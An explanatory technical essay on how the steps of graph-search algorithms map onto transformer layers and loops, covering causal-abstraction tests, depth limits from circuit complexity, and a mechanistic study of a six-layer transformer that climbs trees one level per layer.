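# How the steps of a search algorithm map onto a neural network's layers and loops

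## What it means for a layer or a loop to carry out a search step

A search algorithm finds a path or a plan by repeating one update until it has an answer. Breadth-first search, which finds a shortest route between two points, starts at one point and on each repetition adds every point one link further out. A neural network contains no such instruction. Its designers choose a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes on the results, and training sets the constants in that arithmetic. Some networks nonetheless solve mazes, trace paths through trees or play strong chess, and in several of them researchers have found intermediate results that resemble those of a search. If these networks are in fact searching, it should be possible to state which layer performs which repetition.

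### One graph, three searches

In this example, a directed graph (nodes joined by one-way edges) has six edges: S→A, A→B, B→C, C→G, S→D and D→E. The task is to choose the next node on the path from the start, S, to the goal, G. The options are A and D, and the right choice is A because the branch through D ends at E.

A search step is one repetition of the algorithm's update, and the search state is whatever the algorithm holds after a given step. If Zₜ is the state after t steps and E is the list of edges, the whole algorithm is Zₜ₊₁ = f(Zₜ, E), with the same f every time. A hop is a move along one edge. Here are the states for breadth-first search from S and for backward chaining, which starts at the goal and repeatedly looks up the edge that leads into the current node:

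| Steps done | Breadth-first search: nodes reached from S | Backward chaining: path found so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | G |
| 1 | S, A, D | C→G |
| 2 | S, A, D, B, E | B→C→G |
| 3 | S, A, D, B, E, C | A→B→C→G |
| 4 | all seven nodes | S→A→B→C→G |

Backward chaining has the answer after three steps, because A is a child of S, and it never visits D or E. This efficiency depends on every node in the graph having at most one incoming edge. With more, the algorithm would have to keep track of a set of candidates. Breadth-first search needs four steps to reach G. It also needs some extra bookkeeping, because a set of reached nodes doesn't record which of S's children led to the goal.

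Value iteration keeps a value for every node. G's value stays at 1, and the others start at 0. Each step sets every other node with outgoing edges to 0.9 times the largest value among the nodes its edges lead to. C rises to 0.9 after one step, B to 0.81 after two, A to about 0.73 after three and S to about 0.66 after four, while D and E stay at 0. The search state is the whole map of values, and from the third step on, A is the best move from S according to these values.

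All three algorithms answer A. Nobody could tell from the answer which of them had run, or whether any had.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on internal structure, not behaviour, so a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, is not an optimizer. Under this definition, saying that a network searches is a claim about its mechanism, and the claim is vague until someone says where the steps happen. The location of the steps also affects how much search can stay hidden. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest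 computation a model can do without passing through something a human can read, such as written reasoning. They note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve planning in Markov decision processes, the general setting for value iteration, so a network of limited depth should struggle to plan much in one pass. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that a closely related measure mostly follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly, though designs that carry hidden state from one token to the next could increase it greatly.

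### Layers, positions and loops

Most of the networks in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, and for the graph above each node name in the edge list would be one token. At every token position the network carries a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to it. In the notation of Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning*, the vector at position i after layer ℓ is

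x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ).

The term a comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. Attention compares the content at position i with the content at other positions and copies a weighted mixture of information from them into position i. The term m comes from the MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. In models that predict the next token, attention can draw only on the same position and earlier ones. After the last layer, an output stage turns the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

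Layers add to the residual stream without replacing what is already there, so something that layer 2 contributes can still be present at layer 6. It may also occupy only part of the vector. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers in language models, found that models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there. We therefore specify a place in a transformer by its layer, its token position and a set of directions in the vector, and we call such a place a "site".

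In an untied model, every layer has its own weights. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so a four-layer block run eight times has an effective depth of 32 layer evaluations. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory forward, may also repeat their computation between two outside actions, and each repetition is called a tick. Loops seem well suited to search because search repeats one update f. A loop can reuse a single learned copy of f, whereas an untied model has to learn a separate copy in every layer that needs one.

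### Matching states to sites

An alignment assigns each search state Zₜ a site Πₜ and a translation τₜ that turns the activations there into a value of Zₜ. For backward chaining on the example graph, under one possible alignment, the final token position after layer 2 holds Z₁, and the vector there translates to "C". The alignment's schedule is a function ℓ(t) that maps search steps to layers or loops. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general theory in which sites cannot overlap and activations that match nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover bin.

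Anyone can draw up an alignment. What makes one true is causal abstraction, the requirement that tampering with the algorithm and tampering with the matched parts of the network have matching effects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state it as an equation. Write N for the network, H for the algorithm, x for an input and I←i for the act of forcing the activations I to take the values i. Then H is an abstraction of N under the alignment when, for every input and every such intervention that the alignment can translate,

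τ(N with I←i, run on x) = H with τ(I←i), run on τ(x).

Force and then translate, or translate and then force: the result has to be the same.

Researchers cannot try every value, so they use realistic ones from other runs. An interchange intervention runs the network on a source input, saves the activations at a site, and inserts them at the same site during a run on a base input. Suppose the base is the example graph and the source is another graph on the same seven nodes, with the same start and goal and with edges S→A, A→E, E→G, S→D, D→B and B→C. Backward chaining answers A on both, but after one step its state is C on the base and E on the source. If the source's state replaces the base's, the algorithm looks up the edge into E in the base graph, finds D, confirms that D is a child of S and answers D.

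So the algorithm predicts an answer that neither graph gives by itself. If swapping the vector at the claimed site makes the network answer D, the site is unlikely to have held only the final answer or the identity of the goal, because those were the same in both runs. An answer of D also rules out a site that already held the second step, which is A in the source run.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The choice of swaps matters because a site with no influence on the output would pass every test in which the swap should change nothing. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore concentrates on pairs of inputs for which the swap should change the output.

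A network can answer every input correctly and still fail a test of which neurons hold which of an algorithm's variables. In an example from Geiger and Wu's group, a network computes "p and q" without error from two hidden neurons, and the obvious alignment gives one neuron to p and the other to q. Suppose p is false and q is true, and the first neuron's value is replaced with its value from a run where both are true. The algorithm now has two true values and returns true, but with the weights they list, the network outputs about −0.26, which counts as false. The swap fails because the two neurons hold p and q rotated by 20 degrees. Once the vector is rotated back by that angle, the swaps work every time. A failed test may therefore mean that the alignment is wrong, even if the network does carry out the algorithm, and looking only at whole neurons can miss steps that are there. A successful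 test can also mislead, because a swap may act through a spurious pathway, the subject of *Parasite Features* (2026).

### The schedules a network could follow

The simplest arrangement is one search step per layer. Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes and found this schedule on short paths. Layer 1 gathers the edges and copies the goal to the final position, and each later layer ℓ adds the node ℓ−1 edges above the goal. On the example graph, layers 2, 3 and 4 would add C, B and A respectively, so step t would happen in layer ℓ(t) = t + 1.

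A step can also take several layers, perhaps one to find the relevant edge and another to act on it, in which case the schedule is a multiple of t. A step also need not begin and end at definite layers. The best current illustration comes from arithmetic rather than search. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) traces how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, adds three numbers. No addition has taken place through layer 4. The sum then appears gradually between layers 4 and 11, and the layers in between partly represent several quantities at once. If a search step were spread out this way, a schedule could assign it only a range of layers.

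One layer can also cover several search steps through path merging, which joins two known path segments in one operation, rather than by running the update f several times in a row. The small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), trained to find paths in directed graphs without cycles, store at each node's position a set of nodes reachable from it, and a layer merges that set with the set of one of its farthest nodes. In the example, suppose each node's set already contains its direct successors. One merge adds B to S's set and G to B's set. A second merge combines those two sets, which adds G to S's set. These two merges cover the second, third and fourth steps of breadth-first search. The sets can double in size at every layer, and the search can also run backward, with each node storing the nodes that lead to it.

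The rate may depend on the input. In that study, many merges did not join the largest sets available, which makes sense for models with more layers than their graphs required. Brinkmann and colleagues saw something similar in their tree-climbing network, where the attention head in layer 6 does not act as a climber when the root is four edges from the goal. The schedule is then a function ℓ(t, x) of both the step t and the input x. Averaging over many inputs could make each step look spread over several layers, even if it takes place in one layer on any single input.

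The last arrangement computes segments of the path in parallel and joins them. Brinkmann and colleagues found that, for long paths, the network works backward from the goal at the final token position while other positions work backward from other nodes, and the last layers combine the segments. On the example graph, the final position could work back from G to C to B while another position works back from B to A. Both segments contain B, so one join produces A. The dependencies form a tree with two branches that are computed independently until the join.

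Each of these schedules also applies to loops, where ℓ(t) counts passes through the block. A single pass may carry out one step, part of a step, or several steps.

### Why a chain of steps cannot run backwards

In all of them, the site of each state lies causally downstream of the site of the previous state, which follows from the definitions. Suppose Zₜ₊₁ = f(Zₜ, E), and for some edge list E there are two states z and z′ with f(z, E) ≠ f(z′, E). Suppose also that a correct alignment puts Zₜ at Πₜ and Zₜ₊₁ at Πₜ₊₁. If we run the network on an input with edge list E where Zₜ = z, and replace the activations at Πₜ with ones that translate to z′, causal abstraction requires that Πₜ₊₁ now translate to f(z′, E), so the activations there must change. Changing one site alters only the activations that the network computes from it, so Πₜ₊₁ must lie causally downstream of Πₜ.

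Within one forward pass of a transformer, downstream means in a later layer, or later in the same layer, since attention comes before the MLP. In next-token models, it also means at the same token position or a later one. If each search step depends on the one before it, then ℓ(1) ≤ ℓ(2) ≤ ℓ(3) and so on, where ℓ(i) is the layer that carries out step i.

When a model runs its layers more than once, a later step of the search can happen in an earlier layer. In a looped transformer, the last layer of loop 1 feeds the first layer of loop 2, so steps are ordered by loop first and then by layer. A standard transformer can also pass results back to earlier layers by writing text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that written tokens are its only channel for doing so. For example, step 5 can happen at layer 3 if the model has already written out step 4. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn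 Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) contains the limiting case, a one-layer transformer that can trace a path from goal to root by working recursively on its own outputs. Because it has only one layer, its schedule has to be given in reasoning steps.

The constraint applies to the sites where a state has its effect. Researchers often look instead at where a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity off activations, reads the state best. Because the residual stream retains old contributions, a probe might read Z₁ best at layer 6 and Z₂ best at layer 4 without contradicting the constraint. But if interventions showed that Z₂ had an effect before Z₁ existed anywhere upstream, we would conclude that the network does not compute Z₂ from Z₁. It might have memorised the answer, or be joining segments.

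People describe several quite different things as "non-monotone" search. One is search from the goal end, where a network might find C at layer 2, B at layer 3 and A at layer 4. This is the reverse of the order expected from breadth-first search starting at S, but it is the correct order for backward chaining. Another is building segments in parallel, where a piece from the far end of the path may be ready before a piece near the start, or at the same layer. The constraint allows this because neither piece depends on the other. The mildest case is uneven progress, such as three layers with no progress followed by a merge that covers four hops. Progress in this case is irregular but never goes down.

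An intermediate readout applies the network's own output stage to an earlier layer or loop, as though the computation had stopped there. It is hard to interpret when it gains the answer and then loses it. In the example it would give a preference between A and D, which is not the search state of any of the three algorithms. That preference can swing while the state grows steadily, for instance because another part of the network adds a quick guess to the same vector. It can also swing because a later layer has damaged the state, or because the search is working properly. The last case occurs if we add a smaller reward of 0.5 at E and run value iteration again. After one step D is worth 0.45 and A is worth 0, so the preferred move from S is D. After three steps A is worth 0.73, and the preferred move becomes A. If D had been marked as the correct move, the readout would seem to gain the answer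 and then lose it, even though the search made no mistake. The readout looks the same in all three cases, and only an intervention on the state can distinguish them.

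## How many search steps a fixed number of layers can hold

When each search step depends on the one before it, the steps must run in successive layers, so a fixed number of layers limits how many steps the network can take. A 12-layer transformer that moves one hop per layer can follow a path of at most 12 hops. Adding layers raises this limit but doesn't remove it, because some graph always has a longer path. A faster schedule also raises the limit. On a path of 20 hops, extending a reached set by one edge at a time takes 20 steps, while joining reachable sets takes five.

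### One hop at a time, or twice the distance

Breadth-first search advances one hop per step, so if the only route to the goal is the path v₀→v₁→…→v₂₀, it reaches the goal at step 20.

One attention layer is well suited to one such step, and *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) explains why with an analogy. Faye knows a function f, Grace knows a function g, and Xavier knows a number x from 1 to n and wants f(g(x)), a two-hop lookup. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Faye doesn't know g(x), so she can't tell which entry of f Xavier needs and has to send him nearly the whole table, about n log n bits. The final token position of a transformer is like Xavier because it collects from all other positions at once within one layer. The theorem is that a layer with H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number cannot solve this task on every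 input if H(d+1)p < n log n. For a layer with 12 heads, 768 numbers and 16 bits, the left side is 147,648, so the theorem only applies when n is more than about 11,000. It therefore doesn't rule out a single wide layer taking two hops on a graph of a few dozen nodes.

Doubling works by asking about all pairs of nodes at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, write Bₗ(i, j) for the statement that a path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from i to j, and compute it as follows:

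- B₀(i, j) is true if i = j or the graph has an edge i→j.
- Cₗ₊₁(i, k, j) is true if Bₗ(i, k) and Bₗ(k, j) are both true.
- Bₗ₊₁(i, j) is true if Cₗ₊₁(i, k, j) is true for at least one k.

Each doubling works because any path of up to 2ˡ⁺¹ edges has a node k near its middle with at most 2ˡ edges on either side. Since k isn't known in advance, the algorithm tries every node. B₀ covers one hop, and the next five rounds cover up to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hops, which is enough for the 20-hop path. A 1,000-hop path would take ten rounds.

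Doubling needs more storage than breadth-first search. Breadth-first search keeps one set, which takes one bit per node. Doubling keeps a set for every node, because the set for the middle node k has to be ready before the search from the start reaches k. On the seven-node graph from the first section, doubling takes 49 bits instead of 7, and most of the 49 are for pairs of nodes that are irrelevant to the question.

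### Why no fixed depth is enough

Could a cleverer schedule fit any search into, say, 30 layers? The best available answer comes from the theory of Boolean circuits, which pass an input of fixed length through layers of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a family of circuits, one for each input length n, can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal show that TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer of fixed depth whose numbers have only about log n bits each, even if its width or its number of blank padding tokens grows polynomially with n.

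Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path from s to t. It is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory, so if it were in TC⁰, every problem in NL would be too. Complexity theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NL, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth decides connectivity correctly on graphs of every size.

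This claim is about families of input sizes, so it doesn't imply that a six-layer transformer fails on graphs of 16 nodes, or of 1,000. For any one input length, a constant-depth network could memorise every answer, although it would have to be enormously wide. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, explain why the definition of a family also needs a rule about how its members relate. If a designer could choose an unrelated circuit for each input length, they could hard-code one yes or no per length, and the family could "solve" problems that no computer can solve, such as whether the Nth Turing machine ever halts. The theorems therefore require one simple procedure that constructs every member.

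With that rule and polynomially many padding tokens, constant-depth transformers whose precision grows logarithmically solve exactly the same problems as TC⁰ circuits. Looping the layers about (log n)ᵈ times gives TCᵈ, the class in which circuit depth may grow at that rate. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) had already shown this looping result for one idealised kind of transformer. Svete and colleagues find that neither result changes with extra width or with the choice between the usual soft attention and an idealised hard version, but that holding the precision constant reduces what the network can compute.

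Connectivity belongs to TC¹, so depth of order log n is enough to decide it. Whether it is also necessary depends on a different conjecture. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that machines with limited memory, exchanging messages in rounds, can simulate a transformer using a constant number of rounds per layer. Researchers in distributed computing conjecture that such machines need about log N rounds to tell one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2. If so, a transformer whose width is small compared with the longest distance D in the graph needs depth of order log D to decide connectivity. For networks of that width, doubling would then be the best possible rate, up to a constant factor.

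Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on multi-layer transformers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The task is to apply L functions in sequence, each taking the previous result and a piece of a query as input. A next-token model with L layers cannot do this if H·d·p, the product of heads, width and precision, is at most n raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is the prompt length, but a small model with L+1 layers can. The bound constrains realistic models only at astronomical prompt lengths, so it doesn't show that they are limited to one step per layer in practice. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the threshold for H·d·p is about 1.06, and any usable model is far above it.

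### What doubling needs

The constructions that achieve doubling differ greatly in the resources they need. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer for graphs of n vertices reads the full table of possible edges as n² tokens, followed by n³ blank tokens, one for each triple (i, k, j). Seventeen initial layers mostly work out which pair or triple each position stands for. Then a block of two layers repeats ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. Its first layer fills in C at the blank tokens, and its second fills in B at the edge tokens. One last layer looks up the entry for s and t. The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 vertices and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call limits of the latter size practically unbounded, which is true for depth. But the 128-vertex graph already needs about 2.1 million blank tokens, and the larger one would need around 10²⁸, so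 the number of tokens becomes the limit long before depth does.

Following pointers takes far fewer layers. In the k-hop task that Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky study, each token points to the token that came right after the previous occurrence of the same letter. In "baebcabebdea", the final a points to the b after the previous a, and that b points to c, so the two-hop answer is c. Each position has at most one successor, so it needs to store only one landing place instead of a set. If every position stores where a jump of j hops lands, looking up the entry stored at that landing place gives a jump of 2j hops. They construct a transformer that does k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with constant width, and the small models they trained, with two to six layers, showed the same threshold.

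| Method | Layers for a path of 20 hops | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One hop per layer | 20, plus any setup | one reached set |
| Pointer doubling, Sanford and colleagues | 6 | one successor per position |
| All pairs, Merrill and Sabharwal | 28 on a graph of 21 vertices | 9,702 tokens for edges and triples |

All the doubling methods need the whole graph in the input, because a node in the middle of the path needs a place where its set or pointer can grow before the search from the start reaches it. Information must also be able to move directly between nodes that no edge connects. Attention allows this because it can connect any position to any other position it is able to read. In a graph neural network, nodes pass messages only along the graph's edges, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky restate a proof that on some graphs such a network needs depth that grows as a power of the graph's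 size if its width is small.

The order of the input therefore matters in next-token models, where a position reads only what comes before it. In the k-hop task all pointers lead backwards, so masking causes no problem. Chen and colleagues' prompt instead lists the functions in reverse order of use and puts the query at the end. The positions that hold the functions can't read the query, so they can't select in advance which entries to join. If every position can read every other, on the order of log L layers are enough for the same task.

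Finding shortest paths may require a wider network than deciding whether two points in an undirected graph are connected. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) places shortest paths and directed reachability in a harder class than undirected connectivity. Logarithmic depth is still enough for this class, but the paper's construction needs a width slightly greater than the square root of the input size, while its construction for connectivity needs only an arbitrarily small power of the input size. The paper leaves open whether blank tokens could replace the extra width. Merrill and Sabharwal show that n³ blank tokens can do so for directed reachability.

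### Depth-first search with a look-ahead test

A network can answer a connectivity question with yes or no, but to solve a maze it has to choose moves. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search, which follows one branch until it gets stuck and then backtracks. The model reads the edge list and writes each move as a token, so a longer search takes more tokens, and only the choice of the next move has to fit in the layers.

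The first result is that one layer does this badly. The proof considers a small part of the algorithm, in which the layer gets a list of M edges and a node with exactly one outgoing edge, and must output the node that edge leads to. It uses a game in which Alice holds M bits and Bob wants one of them, at a position Alice doesn't know. For Bob to get his bit, Alice has to send him a message of order M bits. In the graph, Alice's bits determine the end nodes of the edges and Bob's position determines the start nodes. Attention adds up contributions from all token positions, so Alice can compute her share of the sum and send it to Bob in on the order of H·d·p bits. If the layer always gave the right answer, Bob could work out his bit from it. So H·d·p must be at least of order M, which is of order N² on a dense graph with N nodes.

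Two layers are enough to reduce this to order N log N. Each edge's start and end nodes are separate tokens, and with only one layer the end node's vector does not include the start node. In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies the start node into that vector. In the second layer, one attention head raises the score of every child of the current node and cancels the score of any node already in the written trace. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the search backtracks only when no unvisited child is left. Ma and Sojoudi note that this separation concerns the width that a single layer of attention needs, and that the two-layer model doesn't have fewer parameters or a shorter running time.

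On the example graph, suppose this network picks D first. It then writes S, D, E, D, S, A, B, C, G, which is eight moves where four would have done. A network that could look ahead from S would avoid the detour, and Ma and Sojoudi show how additional layers provide this. For k ≥ 3, their k-layer transformer first checks whether any unvisited child of the current node lies within L − 1 hops of the goal, where

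L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³.

The search moves to a child that passes, or makes the ordinary depth-first move if none does. Layer 1 prepares a record for each edge, layer 2 collects immediate neighbours, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the radius, and the last layer makes the choice. Three layers therefore have a horizon of 2, six layers 9 and eight layers 33. On the example graph, A is three hops from G. Five layers, with a horizon of 5, are enough to choose A at S, but four layers, with a horizon of 3, are not. For a goal 20 hops away, seven layers are too few, with a horizon of 17, and eight are enough.

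This construction needs one layer per doubling, where Merrill and Sabharwal's needs two. However, its width has to grow in proportion to the number of nodes, because each edge record stores a whole set as a vector with an entry for every node. The attention also has to be unmasked, because it collects the sets of all the members of that set at once.

Ma and Sojoudi note that a longer horizon does not necessarily make the search better. The test gives only a yes or a no. With six layers, a child one hop from the goal and a child eight hops from it both pass, and the network takes whichever has the lower label, so it may take a long route when a short one was available. The distances also ignore which nodes the search has already visited, so a child can pass because of a route that depth-first search will no longer take. If the goal is 50 hops away, no child passes, and the network may search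 an entire dead branch before the test helps. Ma and Sojoudi give a guarantee on search efficiency only for a stronger policy, which always moves to the child with the least remaining distance.

They prove that gradient training finds the two-layer mechanism, but only for the case where the first layer is fixed in advance and the training graphs are relabelled copies of one skeleton. For deeper networks, they prove only that suitable weights exist, although *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found trained networks that grow reachable sets in a similar way.

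### Serial steps that compress

Some processes that look strictly serial fit in very few layers. A finite automaton, for example, starts in a state q₀ and reads symbols σₜ one at a time, updating its state by qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ). A network that handles one symbol per layer needs T layers for T symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) prove in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that depth of order log T is always enough, with width that grows only polynomially in the number of states. They treat each symbol as a function from states to states. Because function composition is associative, a network can compose the first function with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, then compose the two results, and so on. For 1,024 symbols this takes ten rounds.

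Some automata need even fewer layers. One layer can track whether a light is on after a series of toggles, with attention counting the toggles and the MLP checking whether the count is odd. Two layers can track a walker on a line of squares with a wall at each end, whatever the length of the line or the walk. Liu and colleagues show that every automaton whose algebra is "solvable", a technical condition that excludes things like arbitrary shuffles of five objects, has a solution whose depth doesn't depend on T, though its width can be exponential in the number of states or worse. For the remaining automata, constant depth is impossible unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class of problems that logarithmic-depth circuits of two-input gates can solve. Most theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

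Matching search steps to layers can fail even when a network gives the right answers. In the toggle example, the network's answers are exactly the automaton's, but it computes them with a different algorithm, so its layers don't line up with the automaton's steps. No layer holds the state of the light after the fifth toggle and passes it to the next layer for the sixth.

Merrill and Sabharwal measured how much depth trained transformers need to simulate a hard automaton that tracks shuffles of five objects. They trained each model on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest sequence that the best model of each size could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The depth needed for sequences of length n grew as 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so about five extra layers doubled the length a model could follow. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven symbols. These results fit the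 theory well. However, Liu and colleagues found that the shortcuts their models learned generalised poorly to sequence lengths absent from the training data.

### Games

Chess positions and the legal moves between them also form a graph, but that graph is too large to write into the input. If every position had 30 legal moves, there would be 810,000 possible sequences of four moves. The network receives one position, and the rules of the game determine the rest. Such a graph is called implicit, unlike one given explicitly as an edge list.

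Doubling relies on each node having its own tokens in the input. In an explicit graph, a node ten hops away has them, so its reachable set can start growing there in the first layer. A chess position ten moves away has no token, and the network can't start work on it until that position has been constructed from the one before it. The shortcut theorem for automata doesn't help, because its width grows with the number of states, and here the states would be all the positions of the game. We should therefore generally expect a fixed number of layers to cover only a few lines of play, and the number of moves covered to be roughly proportional to the number of layers.

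Part of a game can still be represented as an explicit graph. If all the other pieces stand still, a knight's route across the board is a path in a graph of 64 squares. A network with one token per square can store a reachable set for each square, so it could double the distance it covers along that route. The same is true of the corridors of a maze. Doubling stops working when a move changes the graph, for example when a capture opens a line or a pushed box blocks a path.

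An opponent causes a separate problem, even in a game small enough to list every position. Paths can be joined at a middle node, but a forced win may have no single middle position, because the opponent chooses which of several positions comes next. The network would have to join plans at sets of positions, and the number of possible sets is exponential in the number of positions. Deciding who wins a two-player game on a listed graph is P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that transformers of depth (log n)ᵈ, for any fixed d, cannot solve such problems for all input sizes unless NC equals P, which would mean that every polynomial-time problem can be solved extremely fast in parallel. So a shallow network probably can't hold a deep search against an opponent, even with a complete list of positions.

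## A six-layer transformer that climbs a tree one level per layer

The theorems above concern weights that could exist, so finding out which schedule training produces requires examining the internals of a trained network. Brinkmann and colleagues did this with a transformer small enough to study head by head. Their network climbs a tree one level per layer when the goal is at most five edges away, but its last two layers do something else when the goal is farther.

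### The task and the model

Every input describes a tree of 16 nodes, numbered 0 to 15, in which no node has more than two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges as pairs of tokens, parent before child, followed by the goal, which is always a leaf, and the root. The network then writes the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. In an example from Brinkmann and colleagues, the root is 10, the goal is 9, and the tree has these edges:

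| Parent | Children |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 14 |
| 3 | 1 and 7 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 15 | 9 |
| 7 | 5 and 6 |
| 6 | 13 |
| 14 | 4 and 8 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 and 11 |

The answer is 3, 1, 15, 9.

The forks make the task difficult. Node 10 has two children, 3 and 14, and the edges to them don't show which one leads to 9. Searching upward from 9 avoids the forks, but the search has to get nearly all the way to the root before the network can write its first token. The network can't write down intermediate results before then, so it has to do the climb within its layers.

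The model has six layers with one attention head each, vectors of 128 numbers and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, with the edges in shuffled order. They report that it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Having a single head per layer makes the model much easier to analyze, because everything the final position holds about the tree must have come through six heads.

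### The climb

At the position of each child token, the head in layer 1 copies in the parent from the token just before, so the position for 9 now holds the whole edge 15→9. At the final position, the head copies in the goal. Results from linear probes support this. After layer 1, a probe at the child's position recovers the complete edge with an F1 score of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before that layer (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1.00 is perfect). At the parent's position the score is only 0.19, because the child token comes later in the prompt. The score for the goal at the final position rises from 0.03 to 1.00.

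From layer 2 onward, the heads can act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the previous layer wrote at the final position, attends to the place in the edge list where that node appears as a child, and copies the parent back to that position. This is the reverse of an induction head, a common pattern in language models. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text, an induction head supplies B when the current token is A, while a deduction head supplies A when given B.

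On the example tree, the final position fills up like this:

| Layer | Node written at the final position | Edge used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (the goal) | none |
| 2 | 15 | 15→9 |
| 3 | 1 | 1→15 |
| 4 | 3 | 3→1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10→3 |
| 6 | no further climb | none |

After layer 5 the chain includes 10, the node where the path currently stands. The node just below it is 3, so the network outputs 3. The climb then starts again at the new final position. Layer 1 copies in 9, layers 2 to 4 write 15, 1 and 3, and the network outputs 1. The network repeats the climb for each token of the path, and each climb is one edge shorter than the last. The number of layers a climb needs therefore depends on the distance from the current node to the goal, not on the size of the tree.

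Layer ℓ adds the node that is ℓ−1 edges above the goal, so a single chain can climb at most five edges in six layers.

Brinkmann and colleagues could read this mechanism from the weights only for the first two layers. The layer 1 head's attention depends only on position. Its weights pair each child's slot with the slot before it, and every slot after the goal with the goal's slot. The layer 2 head's weights pair the goal with the matching child token. In later layers the heads also interact through the MLPs, which made the same calculation intractable, so the evidence for layers 3 to 6 comes from interventions.

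### Testing the schedule by causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing replaces an activation with one from a different input for which the hypothesis predicts the same content. In layer 3, for example, the hypothesis is that the head's output on the tree above carries the information "node 1 is two edges above the goal" and nothing else that matters. The output of the same head on any other tree where 1 is two edges above the goal should then do just as well, even if that tree has a different goal, a different root and different edges everywhere else. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for each head and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

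recovered share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random).

Each L is a loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next token. L_model is the loss of the intact network, and L_random is the loss of a network that gives every token the same probability. A swap scores 100% if it leaves the loss unchanged, 0% if it reduces the network to guessing, and below zero if it makes the network confidently wrong.

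For paths of up to five edges, the swaps recovered close to 100%. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still passed the test, but those in layers 5 and 6 failed, and swapping their outputs caused confident wrong predictions. On these paths, the last two layers therefore carry more than the identity of one ancestor.

A head whose output has no effect also survives every swap of this kind, so the test can't rule that case out. It can't be true of all six heads, since the final position has no other source of information about the tree, but it could be true of one of them on a particular kind of path. An interchange intervention that changes the node would be a more direct test. Suppose the output of layer 3 on the example tree were replaced with its output on a tree in which 14, not 1, is two edges above the goal. A network that runs the algorithm would then look for the edge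 into 14, find 10→14 and write 10 instead of 3.

As further evidence, Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear maps that predict the next token directly from an intermediate layer's activations, skipping the layers above it. They drew the predictions on four trees with paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges. The drawings help to visualise the climb, but they cover too few trees to be more than illustrations.

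### Longer paths

Brinkmann and colleagues also show the attention pattern for a tree with root 12 and goal 15, whose edges the prompt lists in mixed order. The ten-edge path from root to goal is 12, 10, 0, 8, 1, 5, 11, 7, 4, 13, 15. The root's other child, 14, leads through 6, 9 and 2 to a dead end at 3. A chain climbing from 15 in layers 2 to 6 would stop at 5, still five edges below the root, where the network has to choose between 10 and 14.

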